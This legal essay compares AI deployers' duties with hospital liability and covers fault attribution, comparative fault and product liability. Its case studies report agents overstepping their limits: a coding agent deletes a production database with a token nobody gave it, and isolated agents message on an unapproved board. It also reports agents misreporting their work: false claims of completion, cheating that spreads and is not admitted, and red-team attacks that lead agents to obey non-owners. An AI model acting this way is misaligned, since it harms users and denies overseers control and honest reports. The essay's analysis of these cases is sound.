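A hospital must keep its buildings and equipment safe. For a deployer, the equivalent duty is mostly to limit what an agent can reach and to make sure that somebody can undo what it does. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, had problems with both on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident from the customer's perspective in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

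PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the volume and the company's live database stored on it.

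On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. He spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane, because the company also kept separate disaster backups.

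Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane says every Railway token carried full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Both may be partly right. A token that worked only in staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, not in what they can do there, so it seems Crane could not have made one that only changed domains.

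Each of the four companies had some protection in place and could have had more:

| Party | What it had | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the deployer | Written safety rules for the project | A narrower token, stored where the agent could not read it, and a recent backup with another provider |
| Cursor, which made the tool | An instruction against destructive commands, and advertised "guardrails" | A block on such commands until a person approves them |
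| Anthropic, the model's developer | General safety training | Training the model to ask before it uses credentials that nobody gave it |
| Railway, the cloud provider | A 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website, and disaster backups | The same delay for commands sent by software, and clearer choices of token |

Railway's delay looks like the best of these, because it would have worked with any agent and any model, and Railway added it within days. But Railway could not tell that the command came from an AI agent. It received a valid token and ran the command, as it would have for any customer's automated script. PocketOS was the only one of the four that knew both what the agent was working on and how much its customers depended on the database. Keeping a recent backup elsewhere also required no understanding of AI. Crane's defence is that he would never have stored the token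 if he had known its powers, and a jury might well sympathise. That defence would be harder for a hospital to make, since it is supposed to find out what its equipment does before using it on patients.

### Choosing an agent

Silver Cross Hospital lost the Frigo case because it let a podiatrist operate without the training its own rules required. For an agent, test results can serve as the comparable evidence of competence. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing data on how 20 models behave as agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished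 without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The maker is a poor predictor of how often a model cheats, since two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

A deployer that gave a model from the bottom of this list access to patients' records should have to explain why. The smaller differences mean less. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Any count of cheating includes only the cases someone noticed. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own figures show what its detection tool found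 and are not an absolute measure of how a model behaves.

The hospital would also have learned very little from a low score about whether the subagent would copy doses correctly. Gray Swan's test measures shortcuts, and a subagent that never takes one can still copy 0.5 as 5. This matters legally because a patient who sues over a badly chosen doctor has to connect the choice to the injury, as Frigo's expert did. If the hospital had chosen a model that cheats half the time, that choice would help the patient's case if the subagent had made up a dose to get past a check that every field was filled in. It would not help much if the subagent had misplaced a decimal point, because a model with a better score might have made the same mistake.

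The scores may also fail to predict what happens when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did when the record showed the cheat had been accepted.

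Most agents copied a cheat even when it had been caught and labelled "rejected". The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

A hospital can approve its doctors one at a time because reading a colleague's notes does not usually make a good surgeon bad. Vaid's results suggest that a deployer should test the whole team of agents it will run, using the files they will share, and should delete a cheat from those files instead of just marking it as wrong.

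### Supervising work that takes seconds

The staff in Darling and Thompson had days to notice a problem, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A person reading the logs the next morning would have been too late to stop it, so oversight of fast, harmful actions has to mean a check before the action.

Under Darling, nurses were also expected to go over a doctor's head if he ignored the signs. Agents are not well suited to this. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank can stop a junior from speaking up. They think a subagent may likewise fail to challenge a bad request, because developers train models to follow instructions and the models tend to agree with whoever instructs them. They want agents to stop and query requests that pass safety filters but look odd in context. Until agents do this reliably, they are closer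 to the obedient nurses Cardozo described in 1914, and the deployer has to build checks for such requests into the software around them.

A deployer also cannot rely on what its agents report about themselves. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. But a language model writes such a list in response to the question, and the list may not describe what led to the deletion. Railway's record of the command is better evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. A deployer therefore needs records that its agents cannot write or edit.

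Hospitals are liable only for dangers they knew about or should have known about. It is getting harder for deployers to argue, as they presumably would, that nobody could have expected an agent to behave like this. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent went beyond its task and did something to conceal it. The list cannot show how common this is, since nobody counts the uneventful runs. But it is public, and a firm that lets an agent delete things or prescribe drugs ought to have read something like it.

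Constant human approval would be safe but expensive. Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents one expert can supervise as an unsolved problem that depends on the task. One compromise is to loosen supervision in stages. Suppose a clinic let an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical products. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it took effect, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

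This resembles how hospitals supervise a newly appointed surgeon. It is good at finding frequent mistakes but much worse at finding rare ones. If the software made a serious mistake once in every thousand prescriptions, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500. That risk seems acceptable for acne cream but not for the injection in the hypothetical discharge. Unlike a surgeon, an agent can also have its underlying model replaced overnight by a supplier, and a sensible deployer would restart the count whenever that happens.

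### Rules in a prompt

Thompson requires hospitals to enforce rules as well as adopt them, and the PocketOS deletion shows why enforcement matters. Cursor had given the agent a standing instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked, and PocketOS had added rules of its own. These rules were only text in the model's input, so they made the deletion less likely but could not block it. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the real limits have to be in the token system and at the cloud provider.

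The instruction was also narrower than Crane suggests. Deleting storage at Railway is not a command in git, a program that tracks versions of code. A person would see that the rule's purpose covers that deletion too, and the agent's later explanation treated it that way. But a firm that relies on written prohibitions has to think of every destructive command in advance. It can avoid this by never giving the agent a token that can delete the database.

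In this respect a deployer has an easier job than a hospital. Silver Cross needed its board to read a file and turn down a colleague. The hospital in the discharge example could have its software compare each dose with the chart and block any list that does not match. That requires no courage or medical judgment, though somebody still has to decide what happens when the chart is wrong. If the hospital adopted such a rule and then turned off the check to save time, the patient's lawyer could use the written rule against it, as Darling's lawyers used the bylaws.

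Some firms instead write a rule for the user, warning that AI makes mistakes and that important answers need checking. In June 2026, a German court rejected the argument that users can check for themselves, in a case about the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The ruling does not bind American courts, but the argument would be even weaker in the discharge example, because a search summary comes with links and the visiting nurse had nothing to compare the 5 milligrams with. The patient, who suffers if nobody checks, was even less able to do so.

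### Where a firebreak would go

Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks to keep responsibility from fading along a chain of agents. At a firebreak, an agent either accepts liability for everything downstream or asks for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email to someone outside the organisation, than for merely drafting the email.

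Railway's new delay is another way to deal with the first of these. Customers can cancel a deletion for two days, so it is no longer irreversible and the agent can go ahead with less supervision, but nothing similar exists for an injection.

In the discharge example, the natural place for a firebreak is just before the orchestrator sends the nurse her instructions. If the orchestrator stops there, the doctor receives a request to approve 5 milligrams, ideally with the chart's 0.5 beside it, and corrects the mistake in a few seconds. If it goes ahead, the hospital has agreed to answer for the vendor's list and the nurse's visit as well as its own part, and cannot tell the patient to sue the vendor or the nurse instead.

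The hospital, not the orchestrator, should make this choice. A program has no money to lose, so it could accept liability every time, and the firebreak would never stop anything. The hospital would have to decide in advance that injections always need approval and that booking an appointment does not. It would also have to keep the number of requests low, because a doctor who gets 60 in a morning will start approving them without reading and become another moral crumple zone.

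Firms can cap their liability to each other by contract. Suppose the hospital's contract with the vendor makes the vendor pay for errors in the medicine list, up to $100,000, and an error causes $1 million in harm. The hospital compensates the patient in full, recovers $100,000 from the vendor and bears the other $900,000. The cap does not bind the patient, who never agreed to it and can still sue the vendor for negligence.

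But a contract between two firms protects outsiders only as far as the firms choose. They can let injured patients enforce the vendor's promise directly, and American courts will generally respect this if the intention is clear. They can also require the vendor to carry insurance and to hand over its logs after an injury. No clause can make an insolvent vendor pay, however, and firms bargaining over price have little reason to be generous to people outside the contract.

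The rental firms that relied on PocketOS were in a weaker legal position than the patient. They had contracts with PocketOS but presumably not with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and they lost time and money. American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses from a careless party they have no contract with. The hospital duties developed around physical injury, so they would do little for these firms, which would mostly have to depend on whatever PocketOS had promised them.

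### Agents with no hospital around them

All four duties assume that one organisation decides who may work in the building. The comparison can hold for a very large number of agents as long as a single company runs them. In the attack on Hugging Face, according to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. This was a bad failure of supervision, but supervising the agents was clearly OpenAI's responsibility.

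The hospital comparison fits less well when the agents belong to different people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner and ran on its own virtual machine, with persistent memory and access to email. The agents shared chat servers with one another and with people who did not own them. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

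They succeeded in many ways and wrote up eleven cases. Agents followed orders from people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information and ran destructive commands. People impersonating an owner could fool the agents, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Several agents reported finishing a task when they had not. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its own email program without any reliable check that the secret was gone.

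The study was a search for failures, so it does not show how often they happen. The researchers gave the agents more freedom than a careful deployer would, and humans prompted most of what the agents did. Some attacks failed, including an attempt to get help forging an email. Narrower permissions would have prevented many of the problems, and limiting permissions corresponds to the hospital's first duty.

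Confusion about who may give orders is harder to fix with permissions alone. A hospital nurse can usually tell whether the person giving an instruction is a doctor there, because the hospital hired the nurse, approved the doctor and issued the badges. On a shared chat server, an agent may have little more than a display name to identify who is giving an instruction. Each owner can set rules for their own agent, but none can decide whom the other agents should obey.

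In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This suggests that if every agent had a different owner, an owner could choose a well-tested model, supervise it sensibly, and still end up with an agent that learned to cheat from its neighbour. That owner would have no right to inspect the neighbour's agent or remove it from the network.

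A platform that brings agents together could take on part of the hospital's role. Shapira and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Its operator could refuse agents without a named owner, which is Weinstock's idea of a collar, and remove those that cause harm. It is less clear that a court would require this, because a social network does not take charge of anyone as a hospital takes charge of a patient.

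Agents can also reach strangers without a platform. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. The police had not chosen the agent or agreed to work with it, and they could not reasonably require credentials on a public tip line. The only party that could have prevented the tip was whoever gave Claude access to the web and let it submit forms without asking.

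## Finding who was at fault and dividing the loss

PocketOS could work out what had deleted its database because its cloud provider had a record of the command. An injured patient usually starts with much less information. The patient in the hypothetical discharge knows only that a nurse gave an injection and that something went badly wrong afterwards. Until someone shows whose carelessness caused the harm, the patient bears the $1,000,000 loss.

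### An appendix operation and a paralysed shoulder

In October 1939 Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed at a California hospital. By his account, the anaesthetist laid him back against two hard objects near the top of his shoulders before putting him under. He woke the next morning with a sharp pain between his neck and right shoulder. The pain spread down his arm, the muscles around the shoulder wasted away, and he could no longer lift or rotate the arm. A doctor who later examined him attributed the injury to pressure or strain.

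Ybarra sued the doctor who had diagnosed him, the surgeon, the anaesthetist, the hospital's owner and two nurses. He could not say which of them had hurt him, or with what, so the trial judge dismissed the case. The defendants did not all work for the same employer, and they complained that he was trying to make them liable "en masse".

In the Supreme Court of California's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), Chief Justice Gibson revived the claim with a rule called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a court infer negligence from the accident alone if:

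- such accidents do not ordinarily happen unless someone is negligent;
- something in the defendant's exclusive control caused the accident;
- the injured person did not contribute to it.

Ybarra had been unconscious, and the injury was to a healthy shoulder nowhere near his appendix, so only the condition of exclusive control was in doubt. Gibson relaxed it. Every defendant, personally or through employees, had at some point controlled something that might have hurt Ybarra. Gibson thought this was enough to give all of them "the burden of initial explanation". They had access to evidence that Ybarra could not get. Without such a rule, an unconscious patient could recover damages only if the doctors and nurses chose to reveal who had been careless.

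According to the 1949 appeal opinion in Apple Books' *Ybarra v. Spangard*, the judge in the second trial, sitting without a jury, ruled against every defendant. The appeal court upheld the judgment even though the doctors and nurses who had been present testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury.

That outcome is hard to defend as a finding of fact. If one person mishandled the shoulder while the others were busy elsewhere, most of the defendants told the truth and still had to pay. Defenders of the rule reply that medical staff tend to protect one another and that the threat of shared liability gives the innocent ones a reason to speak, but those who saw nothing have no information to give.

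Later courts kept the rule within limits. Gibson had already confined it to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious and under treatment. In *Farber v. Olkon* (1953), the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a mentally ill man hurt during electroshock treatment, because broken bones were a known risk even when the treatment was given carefully. Since 1970, a California statute has made res ipsa loquitur a rule about producing evidence. Once a defendant offers a plausible explanation, the patient has to persuade the jury in the ordinary way.

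Other states disagreed about how far to follow California. Nevada's supreme court refused in 1977 to make a group of hotel guests explain which of them had started a fire with a cigarette, and Minnesota's declined to adopt the Ybarra rule in 1986. New Jersey's supreme court went further than California had in a 1975 case where the tip of a surgical tool broke off in a patient's spine. It held that the jury must find against at least one of the surgeon, the hospital, the supplier and the manufacturer. That rule applies only if the patient is blameless and has sued everyone who might be responsible.

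### Asking a chain of agents to explain

The discharged patient needs an explanation as badly as Ybarra did, because the firms that might pay damages hold all the records. New Jersey's rule looks especially useful because it applied to the maker and supplier of a tool as well as the people using it. But a patient would have to identify every firm in the chain before suing them all, and an orchestrator may have passed work to suppliers the hospital cannot name.

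The inference of negligence is also weaker, because a language model can write a wrong number even if the developer, the vendor and the hospital all took reasonable care, whereas a healthy shoulder does not usually become paralysed during a careful appendix operation. A hospital could use the reasoning in Farber to argue that an occasional wrong dose is a known risk. The patient's best reply is that a hospital aware of this risk should check each dose against the chart. That reply supports an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital but does little to show that anyone else was at fault.

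Gibson assumed that someone in the operating room knew what had happened. When a chain of agents causes harm, possibly nobody knows how. The nurse only has to explain that the instructions specified 5 milligrams and the nurse followed them. The hospital and the vendor can explain their parts if they kept logs. A developer that sees only disconnected requests to its model may have nothing useful to add, and it was never in charge of the patient as the defendants in Ybarra were.

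The shift therefore suits firms that can keep records much better than it suits the nurse. A court could require the hospital and the vendor to explain where the figure changed, and count a missing log against the firm that should have kept it. Otherwise, a firm could improve its legal position by recording nothing. New European product liability rules treat evidence that companies fail to disclose in a similar way.

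### What a log can settle

A provenance record shows who delegated what to whom and what each agent did. For the discharge, a good one would contain the doctor's request, the orchestrator's plan, the part of the chart that the vendor's subagent received, the medicine list it returned, the instructions to the nurse, and the version of each model used. It would also show who set the orchestrator's permissions and when.

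Such a record could settle some disputes quickly. If the subagent received 0.5 and returned 5, the vendor could not blame the hospital's chart. If the plan did not include a comparison with the chart, the hospital could not claim that a check had failed. It would be harder to tell from the record why the subagent wrote 5, or whether a differently worded request would have prevented the error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. Suppose the chart was badly formatted on the day of the overdose, which may or may not have confused the subagent. To find out, an investigator would restore the system to its state just before the mistake, clean up the chart, change nothing else and let the agent continue. If the agent usually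 wrote 0.5 from the clean chart and 5 from the messy one, the formatting probably mattered.

Restoring the system exactly can be hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then ran each state forward with a fixed set of actions and no language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

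An expert witness could easily make the same mistake by rerunning a case five times and treating five matching answers as proof of what happened. The differences did not change the final result in these tests, so they might not have changed a court's conclusion. Exact replay may also be impossible for models that run on a developer's own servers. An investigator would then need many reruns of both the original and the altered version, and could give the court only a probability.

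### A table of responsibility

A log of who did what still has to become a division of fault. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate one. They start with each party's causal contribution:

causal contribution = chance of the harm as events happened − chance of the harm without that party's relevant decisions

Suppose the overdose was certain given what happened. If a comparison with the chart would have cut the chance to 5%, the hospital's contribution is 0.95. If better testing by the vendor would have cut it to 10%, the vendor's is 0.90. These already add up to more than 1, because either precaution alone would probably have prevented the injury, so they have to be scaled down before they can be used to divide the loss. Hu and colleagues also give a party a share only if it could reasonably have foreseen the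 harm. They judge this by what a well-informed party in that role should have known, so a firm cannot avoid a share by failing to investigate.

They record the shares in a "responsibility tensor", which is a table with three dimensions: the party, the harm and the kind of responsibility. For a single harm it reduces to an ordinary table. Here is a simplified one for the discharge, with invented scores for two kinds of responsibility, the design of the system and the oversight of its work:

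| Party | Design | Oversight | Share if both count equally | Share if design counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% | 28% |
| Developer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% | 42% |
| Vendor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20% | 26% |
| Nurse | 0 | 0.2 | 10% | 4% |

With equal weights, the developer's share is half of 0.5 plus half of 0.1, or 30%. If design counts for 80%, the share rises to 42%, which would cost the developer another $120,000 without any new evidence about the overdose.

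Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people have to choose the weights, and they want parties to write them down before anything goes wrong. They think open disagreement about the weights is healthier than hidden value judgments. That is a fair argument for using the table to organise a dispute. But the firms would presumably negotiate the weights without any patient present. It is also unclear how adjustable weights fit with the requirement that shares be proportional to causal contribution, since changing the weights doesn't change what caused the injury.

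Their own example divides responsibility without giving numerical shares. An agent doing a task on the web first searches for the wrong thing and then detours to Google. They assign the bad search to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying its limits, and the detour to the platform operator, for not blocking it. The agent's developer shares responsibility for not testing the parts together. They assign any remaining responsibility to "institutions", such as those that set standards or run compensation schemes. A court dividing a loss among the defendants before it would have no one to assign that share to.

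### Software that looks for the culprit

Reading thousands of log entries is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The main benchmark, Who&When (2025), was built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

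Scores have improved a good deal since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that learns what successful runs look like and passes only the suspicious parts of a failed run to a language model. With this filter, the best combined method found the right agent in 72.3% of failures and the right step in 50.0%. On the 58 failures from hand-built systems, which tend to have longer logs, it found the right step in only 31.0%. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a slightly higher 33.3% on the hand-built systems by training a classifier on a language model's internal activity as it read the log.

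A program can also identify the right agent but the wrong step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of hand-built cases but found the right step in 6.9%. A vendor facing a $200,000 bill would reasonably want to know what its agent allegedly did wrong.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines the points where one agent uses another's work, which suits the discharge well. In one of its cases, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the error. The method checks whether each agent introduced a mistake, passed one on or repaired it. It found the right step in 31.0% of hand-built cases and 54.0% of those from automatically generated systems. Running it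 on all 1,228 failed runs in the paper's tests cost about $1.90.

A mistake at one of these points is still weak evidence of what caused the failure. On the original Who&When cases, a decision the method marked as introducing an error was the decisive step only 11.9% of the time. The figure was 59.5% on one set of cases from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. This benchmark contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying the start of a successful run and inserting a single error. Artificial failures like these seem much easier to diagnose. Jin and colleagues' method found the inserted error in 91.4% of them after training on other cases from the same benchmark.

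A method can also score well because of where a benchmark's correct answers tend to fall. On one set of customer service tasks, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step was right 96% of the time. Many of those failures were omissions, where an agent gave up before doing something it should have done. GPT-4o tended to pick an earlier mistake as the root cause, and its accuracy improved once the researchers told it to count the moment of giving up. Much of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the benchmark was about what "decisive" meant, rather than what had happened.

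Courts would face the same problem. In the discharge, the earliest decisive step is the subagent writing 5, so a method would have to blame the vendor's agent alone to get a perfect score on Who&When. The hospital failed by leaving a check out of the plan, and that omission does not appear as a step in the log. Under negligence law, several parties can be liable for one injury, not just whoever made the earliest mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more realistic because it uses expert labels that allow several defensible answers about the same failure.

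These tools are good enough to help an investigator choose where to start reading, but no one should use them to decide a claim. A method's 72% success rate in identifying the right agent is an average over many failures. The vendor is entitled to evidence about the failure in dispute, so the average alone does not meet the civil standard of "more likely than not".

### Dividing $1,000,000

Suppose the jury has enough evidence to reach a decision, and it assigns 40% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the developer, 20% to the vendor, 10% to the nurse and none to the doctor. This division by percentage is called comparative fault. The vendor has gone out of business without insurance, so someone else has to bear its $200,000 share, and American states differ on who.

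Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. The patient collects $400,000 from the hospital, $300,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the nurse, but cannot collect the vendor's share. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the whole loss from any party at fault, and would probably choose the hospital. The hospital can then demand contribution, meaning that the others repay what it paid on their behalf, but it recovers nothing from the vendor. Some states instead divide an uncollectable share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. The hospital, developer and nurse were 40, 30 and 10 percent at fault, so they pay an additional $100,000, $75,000 and $25,000 respectively.

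| Who bears the loss | Several-only | Joint and several, collected from the hospital | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $400,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer | $300,000 | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Vendor | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Nurse | $100,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Patient | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |

Defenders of several-only liability say that nobody should pay for more than their own fault. Joint and several liability can be very harsh on a rich defendant, which might pay nearly everything despite being only 1% at fault. But several-only liability puts the risk that a defendant can't pay on the patient, the only person in the table who did nothing wrong and had no say in hiring the vendor.

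Reallocation looks fairer, but it makes the nurse pay $25,000 towards the debts of a company the nurse may never have heard of. The hospital is the best candidate to bear the whole $200,000, because it chose the vendor and could have insisted on insurance. Joint and several liability produces that result only if the patient happens to collect from the hospital. If the patient collected from the developer instead, the developer would recover $400,000 from the hospital and $100,000 from the nurse, and would bear the remaining $500,000, including the vendor's $200,000.

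In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as care and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and similar harm. If $700,000 of the patient's loss were economic, the patient would collect all of that and 80% of the other $300,000, for a total of $940,000.

These figures apply if everyone goes to trial and pays what they owe. If the hospital employs the nurse, it is also liable for the nurse's share. If one party settles early, a court has to decide how much to reduce what the others owe, as it did for the hospital in Darling.

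### Contracts that move the bill again

Contribution depends on each party's share of the fault, but an indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover another's liability whatever their shares. Suppose the developer's standard terms require the hospital to indemnify it against claims arising from the hospital's use of the model. Under reallocation, the developer pays the patient $375,000 and then recovers that amount from the hospital. The hospital ends up bearing $875,000 of the loss, although a jury found it 40% at fault.

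Burgess notes that users often accept such terms "with only half a thought", and that the terms make them responsible for using the tool safely. A hospital has lawyers to read the contract, so a court will probably hold it to a clear indemnity, although courts tend to read an indemnity narrowly when it covers a party's own negligence. Like a cap on liability, an indemnity does not bind the patient, and it is no use if the firm that gave it cannot pay.

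### A driver, a dropped phone and Autopilot

In August 2025, a Florida jury divided the loss from a car crash between a human supervisor and the maker of the machine he was supervising. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo in April 2019, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at roughly 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

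The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims. Florida uses several-only liability for such claims, so Tesla owed only its share of the compensatory damages, about $42.6 million. Under joint and several liability, it could have owed the rest too, minus any credit for McGee's settlement. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million.

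The driver was responsible for watching the road and stopped watching it, which is about as bad as a supervisor's conduct can be. Jurors still held Tesla liable for a third of the harm, after the plaintiffs argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and oversold what it could do. This suggests that a company cannot always avoid liability by putting a human in charge, but also that jurors may give the human most of the blame, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts.

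If a jury assigned the nurse 67% of the fault for the discharge, the patient would depend on the nurse, and any insurer or employer covering the nurse, for $670,000. But the nurse has a better defence than McGee, because McGee could have looked up, while the nurse was following written instructions and didn't have the chart.

The case also shows how much can depend on who holds the records. Before the trial, Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find important data from the crash, and their expert recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had failed to produce the data by mistake. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate".

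Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case is pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the jury blamed mainly the driver and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) goes further, asking the court to throw out the whole verdict and to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court struck down only the punitive damages, Tesla would still owe its third of the compensation.

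### One bill for several companies

Even joint and several liability requires a patient to prove that a party was at fault before collecting from it. In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck proposed avoiding this requirement for driverless cars by treating the companies behind a car as a common enterprise, as consumer protection law sometimes does with closely connected companies. A victim would then not have to work out which company had made the mistake. Hannah Sullivan and Scott Schweikart considered the idea for medical AI in the AMA Journal of Ethics in 2019.

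In the discharge case, the hospital, the developer and the vendor would form the enterprise. The patient could collect the full $1,000,000 by proving that the group's system produced the overdose, without needing an expert to find the misplaced decimal point first. The nurse would probably stay outside the enterprise, since the nurse didn't build the system and doesn't profit from it. If the companies split the bill equally and the vendor could not pay, the hospital and the developer would each bear $500,000.

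One objection to a common-enterprise rule is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. Suppose the log shows that the developer's model returned 0.5 and the vendor's code changed it to 5. A jury dividing fault could clear the developer, but under a common-enterprise rule the developer would still pay $500,000. The doctors and nurses who lost Ybarra's second trial could have made a similar objection.

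One answer is that these companies chose to work together and, unlike a patient, can inspect each other, insist on insurance and adjust their prices for the risk. This argument is fairly convincing for a hospital and a vendor with a signed contract. It is less convincing for a developer that sells model access to thousands of customers and knows nothing about this discharge. It makes little sense when an orchestrator recruited a company's agent a minute earlier, because the company may not know what enterprise it has joined.

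Lawmakers could soften the rule by releasing any company that proves its own part worked properly. This would give companies a reason to keep good records, and the patient would still start with a simple claim. But if the hospital and the developer both proved that their parts worked, the patient could claim only against the bankrupt vendor. The softer rule would therefore need to require either that every member carry insurance or that one solvent company pay regardless of what the records show.

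## Liability of the companies that build the models

A common-enterprise rule could make a developer pay for an overdose that its model did nothing to cause. Under product liability, the patient has more to prove, because they must show that the developer's or the vendor's own product was defective. They do not have to prove that anyone at the company was careless, although this helps less in software cases than it might seem to.

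### Three kinds of defect

Many American courts use the definitions in the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998):

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, and the maker is liable however much care it took.
- A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
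- A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

Only manufacturing defects bring strict liability in the full sense. If one infusion pump in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked valve, the maker is liable for any injury the defect causes, even if its inspections were excellent. Whether a design or warning is defective depends on what was reasonable and foreseeable, much as negligence does.

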